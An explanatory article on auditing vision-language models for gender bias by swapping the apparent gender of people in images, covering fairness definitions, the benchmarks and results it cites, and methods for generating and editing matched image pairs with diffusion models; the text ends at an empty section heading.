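# Testing vision-language models by swapping the gender of the people in the picture

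## What a gender-swap test is and what it can show

A gender-swap test checks whether an AI model responds differently to a picture depending on whether the person in it looks like a man or a woman. Testers use it on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and either answer in text or score how well an image and a text match. They show the model two versions of a picture that should differ only in the person's gender, ask the same question about both, and compare the answers. The concern is that a model trained on pictures and captions from the web may have learned to make the same mistakes people make, such as taking a woman in scrubs for a nurse when she is a doctor, or a woman in a boardroom for a secretary.

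*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tests this worry with pictures. One scene shows a person wearing scrubs in a hospital, a man in one version and a woman in the other. The model is asked whether the person is a doctor or a nurse and told to choose only one. Scrubs fit both jobs, so a model fails if it answers "doctor" for the man and "nurse" for the woman. It passes if it replies both times that the picture does not settle the matter, or if it names the same job both times, perhaps because of something else in the scene, whether that job is "doctor" or "nurse".

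Over 20 workplace scenes of this kind, each of the four open models tested, all from 2023, leaned towards the male-dominated job for the men and the female-dominated job for the women, by a statistically significant margin. A failure on one pair is still weak evidence, because the model might also have switched to "nurse" if someone had mirrored the man's picture or simply asked again. Much of the work in a good test goes into ruling that out.

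### From picture to answer

Most models that answer in text have an image encoder, a language model and an interface between them (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *GenderBias-VL*). The encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, and the interface converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The patches then pass through the same layers as the text of the question (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*). The language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and builds its answer from them, so the same picture and question can give different answers on different runs. Models that only match images to texts, such as CLIP, have one encoder for each and output a similarity score, so the tester compares scores.

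No step in this process separates the person's gender from the apron, the lighting or the room. Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal representations of image patches were associated with male or female words, and found that changing the clothing from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association. A tester who changes both the clothes and the face therefore cannot tell which change affected the answer.

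### Apparent gender

Apparent gender is the gender a viewer would infer from the face, hair and clothes in a picture. It may not be the person's own gender, but a model can respond only to what the picture shows. Even an object with no gender of its own can have an apparent gender. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who worked with computer-generated faces, point out in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that onlookers will call the Venus de Milo female and Michelangelo's David male, although both are marble.

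Nearly all gender-swap tests reduce gender to two values, male and female. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reason that appearance is a poor guide to whether someone is non-binary, and neither people nor models use the label much when they annotate pictures. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a vision-language model that could choose "nonbinary" did so for 332 of 5,675,715 detected people. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the two-way scheme adds to the erasure of non-binary people from AI datasets, and that labelling by looks can misgender people. A gender-swap result therefore covers people who look like men and people who look like women, and doesn't show how the model treats anyone else.

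A swap test also misses the gender a model assumes when a picture doesn't show it, because every picture in the test shows a recognisable man or woman. Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters images of faceless or obscured figures at work. When asked to describe the scene, three of the four almost always used the word "person". When told to guess the gender, the models labelled 88 to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women.

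### Why unrelated photos are weaker evidence

The obvious alternative is to collect photos of men and photos of women, ask the model the same question about each, and compare the averages. Large collections exist for this, such as *FACET* (2023), which contains 32,000 images of 50,000 people, labelled by perceived gender presentation.

But the two sets of photos differ in more than gender. Suppose that 70% of the men but only 30% of the women are in an office, and that a model answers "manager" for 80% of people in offices and 20% of people elsewhere, regardless of gender. It will call 62% of the men managers (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 38% of the women. The gap is 24 percentage points, even though gender had no influence on any answer. If the tester had instead changed only the apparent gender of the person in each photo, the gap would have been zero.

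Real photo collections have this problem. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on four widely used photo sets, including FACET, to guess a person's gender without seeing the person. From a list of the objects in the photo, the classifiers were right 71 to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. The objects are therefore a confound, meaning something other than gender that differs between the compared pictures and could explain the tested model's answers.

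Confounds can change which trait appears to cause the errors, as well as the size of the gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues re-examined a finding, from portraits of members of parliament, that gender-classification software made most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women. Almost no light-skinned woman in those portraits had short hair, so hair length and skin colour were correlated. When they varied each trait separately on matched synthetic faces, the errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not on skin colour.

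Averages over real photos can still be useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, because they describe the disparity that people like those in the photos would encounter, whatever its cause. But they are a poor guide to whether gender caused the disparity.

### Two ideas of fairness

The two methods rest on two definitions of fairness. Group fairness compares rates across groups. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) lists the common versions. Demographic parity requires the model to give the favourable output to each group at the same rate. Equality of opportunity requires this only among the people for whom the favourable output is correct.

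Counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, and concerns one person at a time. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here a is the person's actual gender, a′ is the other one, and x is whatever else the model's user observes about the person. Ŷ with a subscript is the output the model would give if the person had the gender in the subscript and the background facts that gender does not influence stayed the same. The equation requires every possible output y to be as likely with the actual gender as with the other. This is a form of individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly. Kusner and colleagues define who counts as similar by comparing the person with a hypothetical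 version of the same person.

A model can satisfy the group definition and break the individual one. For example, a model might be tested on ten image pairs, each with one picture of a man in scrubs and one of a woman in scrubs. In five pairs it calls the man a doctor and the woman a nurse, and in the other five it does the reverse. Men and women are each called doctors half the time, so demographic parity holds, yet the answer changes in all ten pairs. A model that satisfies the individual definition on a set of image pairs must also satisfy the group one on that set, because if no answer changes, the averages are equal. *GenderBias-VL* adopts individual fairness for this reason. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a matching score, the share of individuals whose predicted label would change. Its counterpart for pictures is the flip rate.

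However, an image swap tests for less than counterfactual fairness, the definition it borrows. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars, but so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Under counterfactual fairness, changing a driver's race also changes what race influences, including the likely colour of the car, so the price changes and the pricing is unfair. An auditor who changed the race on the form but left the car red would miss this. A gender swap that keeps the clothes and the room fixed has the same limitation. If a model rates everyone in an apron as poorly paid, and women wear aprons more often than men, the model still passes the test.

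Some critics object to the idea of switching gender while holding everything else constant. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that social meanings such as "maths is for men" are part of what the category of sex is. On this view, sex is not a separate cause of, say, someone's choice of university department, and one cannot change the category while keeping those meanings fixed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

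The objection has less force against a picture test, because the tester changes pixels and makes a claim only about how the model responds to them. But it applies again when the tester has to decide which features, such as hairstyle, belong to gender and which belong to "everything else". *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edited only faces, except for small changes to hair or accessories where the result would otherwise look implausible. That rule is reasonable, but another team could choose a different one.

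### How the method came from text

Researchers first ran such swaps on sentences. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In one of their sentences, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she" knew it was too late. The pronoun can only mean the paramedic, and it still does if "he" replaces "she". Human readers agreed with the intended answer on 718 of 720 sentences. Changing the pronoun's gender changed the software's answer in 68% of the male-female sentence pairs for an older rule-based system, 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural one. Rudinger and colleagues warned that a test like this can demonstrate gender bias but cannot prove its absence. The same is true of tests with pictures, since a model that passes on pictures of people in scrubs may fail on pictures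 of people in boardrooms.

Text suits the method because replacing "woman" with "man" in a sentence about shopping changes the gender but leaves the grammar and the rest of the meaning intact, as Lee and colleagues note. But *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the 2018 sentences and found that 17% of the templates needed rewording to work with singular "they". It also found that models did worse with "him" and "her" as objects than with "he" and "she", a difference the original set had ignored. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) notes that Spanish has different words for a female and a male engineer, so the grammar alone can reveal the answer. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, swaps the gender and name in case descriptions but leaves out 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, where the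 swap would make no clinical sense.

With pictures, the swap is the hard part because there is no single word to replace. A tester can ask an image generator for "a female doctor" and then "a male doctor", but even a small change to the prompt can also alter the background, as Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) point out in *SocialCounterfactuals*.

### Three questions a test may ask

A change in the answer between the two versions can mean different things, so it helps if testers decide beforehand which one they are looking for.

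**Does the model do the task less well for one gender?** Testing this requires questions with a correct answer. Xiao and colleagues generated pictures of chief executives, made a version of each with the other gender, and offered "chief executive" and "executive secretary" as options. If a model gets the man right and the woman wrong over many pairs, its accuracy is lower for women. This pair of occupations was among those with the most severe bias. The result depends heavily on whether the pictures really show chief executives, since the intended answer came from the prompt used to generate them.

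**Does it judge one gender differently?** The questions used to test this may have no right answer. Chen and colleagues showed five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two edited versions of the same photo and asked who appeared to earn more. The models' choices favoured men, but they favoured women when the question was whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, so a result on one question may not hold for another. Because the models saw both versions at once and had to pick one, even-handedness could appear only as a split near 50% over many comparisons.

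Some models change their answers after almost any change to the input, so a different answer after a gender swap may not be a response to gender. The best evidence on this comes from text. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed some of its diagnoses when the patient's gender changed, but comparison with harmless edits to the wording suggested that most of this was general sensitivity to the prompt. Such instability is a problem for anyone relying on the model's diagnoses, but it would be a mistake to call the model sexist on this evidence.

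### The steps of an audit

1. Choose a task whose right answer does not depend on gender.
2. Make the image pairs, with an image generator or by editing real photographs.
3. Check that only the apparent gender changed.
4. Ask the same question about both versions, vary the order of the answer options, repeat the runs and record refusals.
5. Score how often the answer changes, in which direction, and by how much accuracy differs.
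6. Run harmless edits on the same pictures and compare.
7. Work out whether there are enough image pairs to tell bias from noise, preferably before paying for the answers.
8. Decide what a confirmed difference means for the model's intended use, and report it with its limits.

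## Choosing a task whose right answer does not depend on gender

A changed answer is a mistake only if the right answer stayed the same. Suppose a model is asked what the person in the picture is holding, and it answers "stethoscope" for a man and "headphones" for the woman who replaces him. At least one of those answers is wrong, because the object is the same in both pictures. But a model that writes "his" for the man and "her" for the woman is right both times. The tester should therefore write down the right answer for each version of the picture before collecting any answers from the model.

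| Kind of question | Example | Right answer after the swap | What a changed answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is fixed | What is the person holding? | The same | An error on at least one version |
| The answer follows gender | Does "his" or "her" fit the caption? | The other pronoun | Correct, if each pronoun fits its picture |
| The picture holds no answer | What does this person earn? | "Cannot tell", both times | The model's guess may depend on gender |
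| Sex is relevant | Could this patient be pregnant? | Depends on the medical facts | Either sound reasoning or bias |

Whether a question has a fixed answer depends as much on the picture as on the wording. "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" has a fixed answer if the name badge is legible, but not if the picture shows only scrubs, as in Fraser and Kiritchenko's test.

### When the answer is fixed

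Results are easiest to interpret when each question has a fixed answer, because the tester can mark every answer right or wrong and compare accuracy. But the comparison reveals little if the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) asked three open models about 2,112 photos, half of men and half of women, after replacing words such as "man" in the questions with "person". One model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, had error rates of about 99% for both men and women, so the 0.3-percentage-point gap between them is little evidence of fairness. Its error rate fell to about 42% when the prompt included two worked examples, so it had probably been failing at the format of the task.

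Another model, Phi-3.5-vision, did 6.4 points worse on the photos of men. But the photos showed different people and came with different questions, so the questions about men may have been harder. Asking the same question about both images in a pair rules out that explanation.

### When the answer follows gender

Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, built a test in which the right answer changes with the person's gender. Their dataset has 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. Of these, 230 show one person with a work object, and the other 460 show two people, such as a doctor and a patient. The model has to choose between "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient", where the pronoun refers to the doctor. For models like CLIP, Hall and colleagues compared the similarity scores of the two captions. For captioning models, they compared the probabilities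 of "his" and "her" as the next word after "the doctor and".

The flip rate does not indicate bias here, since a perfect model would change its answer on every image pair. Hall and colleagues instead used the accuracy gap, which is accuracy for men minus accuracy for women. The table gives their results for four of the eight models, with the gap in percentage points. A negative gap means the model was more accurate for women.

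| Model | One person: accuracy (gap) | Two people, same gender: accuracy (gap) | Two people, different genders: accuracy (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% (−14) | 79% (−18) | 36% (−35) |
| SLIP | 77% (+14) | 51% (+12) | 34% (+17) |
| BLIP-2 | 92% (−9) | 93% (+6) | 60% (+9) |
| GIT | 96% (−7) | 97% (−7) | 48% (−47) |

When the picture showed a man and a woman, seven of the eight models were right at most 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. These pictures also had some of the largest gaps, so the gaps may not have measured bias at all.

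Suppose that a model ignores the picture and picks "her" 70% of the time. It will be right for 70% of the women and 30% of the men, so its average accuracy is 50% and its gap is −40 points. In general, if it picks "her" with probability q, the gap is

$$(1 - q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

If a model chooses pronouns without regard to the picture, its accuracy gap (accuracy on men minus accuracy on women) can take any value from −100 to +100 points while its average accuracy stays at 50%. GIT scored 48% on the mixed pictures with a gap of −47, which is close to what such a model would produce if it picked "her" about three-quarters of the time. A preference for one pronoun is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that the model is worse at interpreting pictures of men.

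### Weak ability or bias?

Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities*, studied this problem using the 230 pictures of a man with a woman. They first checked which person's part of the image CLIP matched most closely to a single word. CLIP matched "man" and "woman" to the right person in 94% of the pictures. It matched the occupation's name to the right person 77% of the time when the worker was a man and 63% when the worker was a woman. CLIP could therefore match people to their gender, and less reliably to their occupation, but it did badly when a caption required it to combine the two.

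Darur and colleagues then added a cue about where to look, either by putting "on the left" or "on the right" in the caption or by drawing a red circle around the worker. CLIP's gap shrank from −37 points to −20 with the words and to −33 with the circle. The gap of one version of OpenCLIP, a similar model, grew from −18 to −29 with the words and to −24 with the circle. BLIP-2's gap, which they tested only with the words, went from −28 to +28.

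Darur and colleagues conclude that earlier tests probably overestimated CLIP's bias, but the evidence for this is thin. With the words added, CLIP was still right only 48% of the time, so its new gap is as hard to interpret as the old one. The circle changed the gap by 4 points, a net difference of about five pictures among the 115 for each gender. The figures for a second version of OpenCLIP are also inconsistent. Its accuracies with the added words were 63% for men and 31% for women, a gap of +32, but Darur and colleagues list the gap as −32 and count it as a stronger lean towards women.

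The two teams also got different results for BLIP-2 without hints. On the mixed pictures, Hall and colleagues found a gap of +9 and Darur and colleagues found one of −28, although average accuracy was almost identical (60% and 61%). The gaps differ possibly because Hall and colleagues compared the probabilities of the next word, while Darur and colleagues compared those of whole captions. The safest conclusion from both papers is that an accuracy gap means little unless the model does the task clearly better than chance.

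Newer models can mostly do the task. Xiang and colleagues ran six open models on 394 of the VisoGender photos. With two people in the picture, the error rates were 16 to 24%, compared with 24 to 57% for the eight models of 2023 on the full set. The newer models' rates combine same-gender and mixed pictures, so the mixed ones may still be much harder. With one person in the picture, Qwen3-VL made only two mistakes in 138 photos. But MiniCPM-o 2.6 chose the wrong pronoun for 19 of 69 women and none of the men, while Phi-3.5-vision did so for 9 of 69 men and none of the women. Because these models are otherwise good at the task, such one-sided errors are much better evidence of unequal accuracy than anything in the 2023 results for mixed pictures.

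They don't carry over to other tasks. When Phi-3.5-vision wrote captions for 2,130 photos, its errors about gender were almost even, with a difference of 0.1 points. Captions that avoided gendered words counted as correct. CLIP's results also differed by task in 2023. It was more accurate with women's pronouns, but it tended to rank pictures of men higher when Hall and colleagues gave it captions with "their".

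Examples in the prompt can also sway the results of tasks with gendered answers. After eight examples that all showed women, MiniCPM-o 2.6 went from a gap of about 27 points in favour of men to about 27 points in favour of women. On the questions with fixed answers, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. A tester who uses a pronoun task should therefore leave examples out, or at least balance them and report what they were.

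### When the picture holds no answer

A photograph doesn't show what someone earns, yet most models will guess if the prompt requires an answer. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark REFLECT on such guesses. They took 48 photos of people at work and edited the faces to show ten combinations of race and gender, which gave 480 pictures. They tested five models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2, Qwen3-VL-Plus and DeepSeek-VL2, though not all of them have usable results on every task.

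In the forced-choice task, the model sees two versions of one photo and has to pick A or B. The questions are who appears to have the higher income, who appears more educated, and whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Each photo yields 45 pairings, so there are 2,160 comparisons per question. Chen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, kept only the consistent choices, and discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because of refusals.

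The choices favoured men on income and women on approachability. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to pick the male version, while Llama and Qwen had weaker and more mixed preferences. The choices on income also varied by race, with the Black female versions often losing to nearly every other group and the white male versions often winning.

The preferences on income were very consistent. One group won more than nine times out of ten in 79% of Gemini's pairings between race-gender groups and in 71% of GPT-5's. On the question about whom to approach, Gemini's share was only 3%. Forced choice can detect a slight leaning but can't measure its size, because a model will pick the man every time whether it puts his income $100 or $50,000 above the woman's.

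In the multiple-choice task, the model sees one picture at a time and picks one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education. The average salary bracket was higher for men in all four models with usable results, and the gap was largest in GPT-5. For education, GPT-5 and Llama chose higher levels for the women, while Qwen chose higher levels for the men. Yet GPT-5 favoured men when it compared two people's education using the same pictures.

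That reversal may be partly noise. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each average difference would vary with a different selection of source photos. Of eight combinations of model and question, only one had a gender difference clearly distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek-VL2 often gave the same answer whoever was in the picture, so its averages were uninformative, and passing a swap test this way would not show that the model was fair.

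In the **salary recommendation** task, the model plays a hiring manager. It receives a job title, a short biography without names or gendered pronouns, and one of the edited portraits, and must reply with a salary in dollars. Pairing each portrait with all 50 biographies for its occupation gives 24,000 cases per model. This task is the closest of the three to a real decision, because the biography supplies relevant evidence and the model could set a salary without using the face.

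The gender differences were generally smaller than the racial ones. With all occupations pooled, none of the three models with reported results (GPT-5, Gemini and Llama) showed a statistically significant effect of gender. Tests of single occupations found significant differences for cooks with Llama and for cooks and lawyers with Gemini, but none with GPT-5. Three of the 18 tests were therefore significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Chen and colleagues point out that opposite effects can cancel in pooled data, so the pooled result doesn't prove that gender had no influence. Still, someone who had seen only the forced-choice results on income would have expected a much larger effect on recommended pay.

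### Asking the model for society's stereotypes

The prompts may be one reason for the contrast. Only the forced-choice prompt states that the model is taking part in a study of stereotypes and instructs it to imitate the snap judgements that members of the public would make from someone's looks. It also states that these judgements may be socially undesirable.

This turns the question about income into a question about what other people think. If most people would guess that the man earns more, then "the man" is the correct answer, and an unprejudiced model that knows society well would give it every time. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make a related point about text-only models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They separate questions of fact from questions of value, and warn that a third group of tests, which measure associations, do not specify whether the answer should describe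 the world as it is or as it should be. They note that associating women with shopping may seem harmful, but a model needs to know of that association to recognise the stereotype.

The forced-choice results are therefore good evidence that the models have learned certain stereotypes and can apply them to a face. Some kinds of biased behaviour require this knowledge, so it is worth measuring. The results do not show that the models' own estimates follow the stereotypes, or that the stereotypes would affect the salaries they recommend. The task is also an incomplete measure of knowledge, because checking whether a model describes society accurately would require comparing its answers with those of real people shown the same pictures.

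The smaller effects in the other two tasks also can't be attributed to the missing instruction, because those tasks differ in format too. Chen and colleagues varied the forced-choice prompt only by describing the pictures as either two versions of one person or two different people, which hardly affected the results. Running the same comparisons with and without the sentence about society would be a better check. If the preference for men on income remained without that sentence, the case for bias would be considerably stronger.

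### Letting the model answer "cannot tell"

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) lets models answer "cannot tell", which a careful person would say but REFLECT's prompts don't allow. It showed eight models 1,505 real photos of faces and asked 38 multiple-choice questions about each, on hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. For 21 of the questions, such as whether the person poses a security threat or is a pilot or a flight attendant, "cannot tell" is the sound answer. Most of the others supply the evidence in words. In one, the model is told that the candidate has completed the interview and meets every criterion, and is asked whether to shortlist them, so the sound answer is yes whatever the face looks like.

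Without this mixture, a model could get a perfect score by never committing to an answer. The share of sound answers ranged from 94% for Ovis2.5 to 22% for Llama-3.2-Vision. An answer outside the listed options counts as unsound, so too much caution can also lower a model's score. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 reached only 67% on the hiring questions, although it rarely assigned people a role without evidence.

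Llama-3.2-Vision gave a definite answer to 99% of the questions about role or status that cannot be answered from a face, and this rate differed by at most 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups. Khazaie and colleagues rightly use this to show that a model can treat groups equally while constantly guessing without evidence. But their measure records only whether the model gave a definite answer, not which answer it gave. A model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would also show no difference between groups. Comparing the answers across image pairs would reveal this bias.

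Khazaie and colleagues directly compared the rates of harmful answers, such as not recommending a qualified candidate for interview. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave such answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women. The difference is under 3 percentage points, but the men's rate is more than four times the women's. The photos show different men and women, and the researchers give no confidence intervals, so the figures can't establish that gender was the cause. However, their questions work with any labelled set of faces, and a tester could use them unchanged on gender-swapped image pairs.

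They also asked 31 open-ended questions and had a language model flag biased replies. InternVL3 gave sound answers to 88% of the multiple-choice questions, but 10% of its free-text replies were flagged, compared with 1.8% of GPT-5.2's. Good multiple-choice answers evidently don't guarantee unbiased free-text replies, but some of these prompts have the same defect as REFLECT's instruction about society. One asks what concerns a security officer might incorrectly have about the person. A model that complies has to name a prejudice, so its reply may be flagged only because it answered the question.

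Offering "cannot tell" also has a drawback, because a model that has learned to decline questions about strangers' incomes may still let gender influence a salary recommendation, where declining isn't an option. The two formats are therefore complementary. Including "cannot tell" tests whether the model guesses when it shouldn't, while requiring an answer tests how gender affects its guess.

### When sex is relevant

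In some tasks, treating everyone alike is a mistake. A model that helps assess abdominal pain should consider ectopic pregnancy for some patients and not others, and giving the same list of possible causes for everyone could be dangerous. Wang and colleagues give a legal example, the American military draft, which applies only to men. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups, so a model can do well on those benchmarks and still be wrong about the draft.

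Their remedy, developed for text, tests both abilities side by side. Each of their eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. One score measures how often the model draws a distinction when it should, and another measures whether it does so only when it should. In one question, a shop bans headwear, and the model has to pick which item the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

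Pictures add a further difficulty, because a swap changes how a person looks, and looks are only a rough guide to the medical facts. A transgender man may be able to become pregnant, and many women cannot. For many questions that depend on such facts, the best answer to both versions of the picture is to ask the patient or consult the record. An answer key is therefore hard to write without a clinician's help, and testers who don't have that help should leave these questions out. Testers who include them should score them separately, because a general flip rate would count medically justified changes in the answer as bias. EQUITRIAGE, the text-based audit of emergency triage, excluded pregnancies and prostate complaints from its swaps.

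A tester can also exclude too many questions. A patient's sex may be relevant to the cause of their chest pain, but that doesn't make it relevant to whether they deserve to be believed about the pain. The tester has to decide whether the right answer depends on gender for each question, not for medicine as a whole, and should settle doubtful cases before seeing any of the model's answers.

### Matching the task to the purpose

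The best task depends on what the tester wants to find out, and usually on how people will use the model.

Questions with fixed answers suit a model that describes pictures or finds objects in them. The tester should first run a short trial to check that the questions are neither far too easy nor far too hard for the model. If the model writes captions, the tester also needs to know whether it gets people's apparent gender right. Pronoun questions can measure this if the tester reports accuracy for men and women separately and keeps pictures of one person separate from pictures of two. Recording gender-neutral wording is also useful, because a model that always writes "person" avoids misgendering anyone but may be less useful to someone who cannot see the picture.

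If a model will help judge people, its test should resemble the actual decision. A recruiter's software receives an application with a photo attached, so the test should supply an application and vary only the photo, as REFLECT's salary task does. The options should include "cannot tell" if the real system can decline to answer or pass the case to a human. Some questions should state the relevant qualifications, so that if the model disregards them for one gender, the error can't be excused as a guess.

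Forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two pictures, suits research into what a model has learned about men and women. It can detect leanings that other formats miss, but the result is best described as a preference between two pictures, or as knowledge of a stereotype if the model was asked for one. It is a poor way to predict how much less a woman would be offered than a man.

One task is rarely enough to support a general conclusion about a model. The same model can favour men on income and women on approachability, or write unbiased captions but make more pronoun mistakes for one gender than the other. Xiang and colleagues warn against diagnosing a model from a single dataset or task, and most of the results above support that warning. If the budget allows only one task, the conclusion should name it, for example by saying that the model "recommends lower salaries for women"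 rather than that it "is biased against women".

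## Making image pairs with image generators

Pairs of photographs that differ only in the person's gender are rare, so testers have to make them. An image generator can produce thousands of pairs for any occupation and setting. The hard part is getting it to change the person without changing the rest of the picture.

### Why two separate prompts fail

Most generators in these tests are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A neural network then starts with a grid of random values and removes noise from it over many steps, using those numbers to guide each step. A decoder converts the final grid into pixels. The random grid depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt and seed produce the same picture.

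Replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt while keeping the same seed can also change the objects in the picture. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They wrote male and female versions of sentences about a person and generated both pictures from the same seed. In all five sets of prompts, the objects differed by gender far more than chance would explain. With version 2.0 and one set of 16,507 captions, 78% of the salads and 69% of the children appeared in the women's pictures, while 91% of the baseball teams appeared in the men's.

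This happens because a prompt leaves most of the picture open, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever it associates with the prompt's words. Wu and colleagues found that objects named in the prompt mostly turned up equally often for both genders, and that the differences were concentrated in objects the prompt didn't mention. They therefore advise users to name more objects. This should help, but a named object can still change in colour, size or position. Even replacing "person" with "man" altered 36 to 39% of the picture on one measure of structural difference. If the woman ends up next to a salad and the man next to a baseball team, a difference in the tested model's answers reveals little about the effect of gender.

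### Generating both versions together

A better method makes the two pictures at the same time and forces them to share a layout. It relies on cross-attention, the part of the generator that links words to places. At each step, the generator computes how strongly every word influences every region of the picture:

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Each row of Q describes a region of the unfinished picture, each row of K describes a word, and d is the number of values in a row. The softmax makes the influences on a region add up to 1. The columns of M are therefore maps, one per word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) introduced a way to copy these maps from one picture to another, since the layout depends on them. For a gender swap, it works as follows:

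1. Start both pictures from the same noise.
2. At each step, compute the maps for "a photo of a male doctor".
3. Use the same maps for "a photo of a female doctor", so that "female" acts on the regions where "male" acted and the other words keep their places.
4. After a chosen share of the steps, stop copying and let the second picture finish with its own maps.

The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) calls this a word swap. Copying in too few steps lets the background change, while copying in too many can prevent the person from changing. No single share of steps suits every picture, so for *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard and colleagues drew the share at random between 10% and 90%, made 100 candidates for each set of captions, and then filtered them.

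They also extended the method from pairs to larger sets. One kind of set has 12 pictures of the same scene, one for a man and one for a woman of each of six races. Another combines gender with five physical descriptions (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed), and a third combines those descriptions with race. The captions covered 260 occupations, and the generator produced 5.4 million pictures in 312,000 sets.

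Filters removed more than 95% of the sets. Filtering with CLIP removed pictures that didn't fit their captions or differed too much from the rest of their set, which left 21,359 sets. A filter for indecent pictures removed 243 more. The last filter removed sets in which CLIP failed to identify the intended gender, race or physical trait in enough of the pictures. The final dataset has 170,832 captioned pictures in 13,824 sets, covering 158 occupations. The sets that vary gender contain about 73,000 male-female pairs.

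In a preliminary study for the dataset, *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) checked 1,200 pictures by eye. They judged 90.8% to show the right occupation, gender and race. They couldn't tell the person's gender in 5.2%, usually because the person was facing away. The generator failed to produce a woman in 2.2% and a man in 0.8%, and the person was out of frame or out of focus in the remaining 1%.

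Of the pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women, 12% did not show a woman, while all of those meant to show Middle Eastern men showed a man. The last filter raised the share of correct pictures to 99% for men and 96% for women, according to the later *SocialCounterfactuals* paper.

A gender-swap test needs both pictures in a pair to be right. If 90.8% of single pictures were right and errors were independent, only about 82% of pairs would be usable. The true share was probably higher, since a person who faces away in one version is likely to face away in the other. More importantly, the check covered occupation, gender and race but not whether the clothes and background matched, so a pair could pass with a man in a suit and a woman in a cardigan.

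### Generating one version, then editing it

The other approach is to make one picture and then alter it. Fraser and Kiritchenko did this largely by hand in 2023 for PAIRS, the dataset with the doctor-or-nurse scene. They prompted Midjourney, a commercial generator, for a scene such as a person cooking dinner. Once they had an acceptable picture, they used Midjourney's "variation" command with changed prompts until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly the same scene. They inspected every set and accepted small background differences that a human observer would consider irrelevant.

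Xiao and colleagues automated the approach for GenderBias-VL:

1. They took 248 occupations from US labour statistics and had ChatGPT write five prompts for each combination of gender and occupation, such as "a female chief executive".
2. Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of the generator, made 20 pictures from each prompt.
3. InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, made the other version of each from "turn her into a male" or "turn him into a female".
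4. Software removed indecent pictures and those without exactly one person. It also removed pairs in which CLIP's guess at the person's gender was wrong for either version.

Editing in both directions, from man to woman and from woman to man, can keep damage done by the editor from looking like gender bias. Suppose the editor always blurs small objects, which makes the tested model 5 percentage points less likely to recognise a dentist of either gender. If every original showed a man, the model would do 5 points worse on the edited women and would look biased. If half the originals show women, the model also does 5 points worse on the edited men in that half, and the average gap is zero. This works only if the edits do equal damage in both directions. It also doesn't protect the flip rate, because a blurred instrument can change the model's answer on a pair whichever picture was the original.

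None of the filters checks whether the background and clothes stayed the same, or whether the picture shows the occupation clearly enough for anyone to name it.

### From pictures to questions

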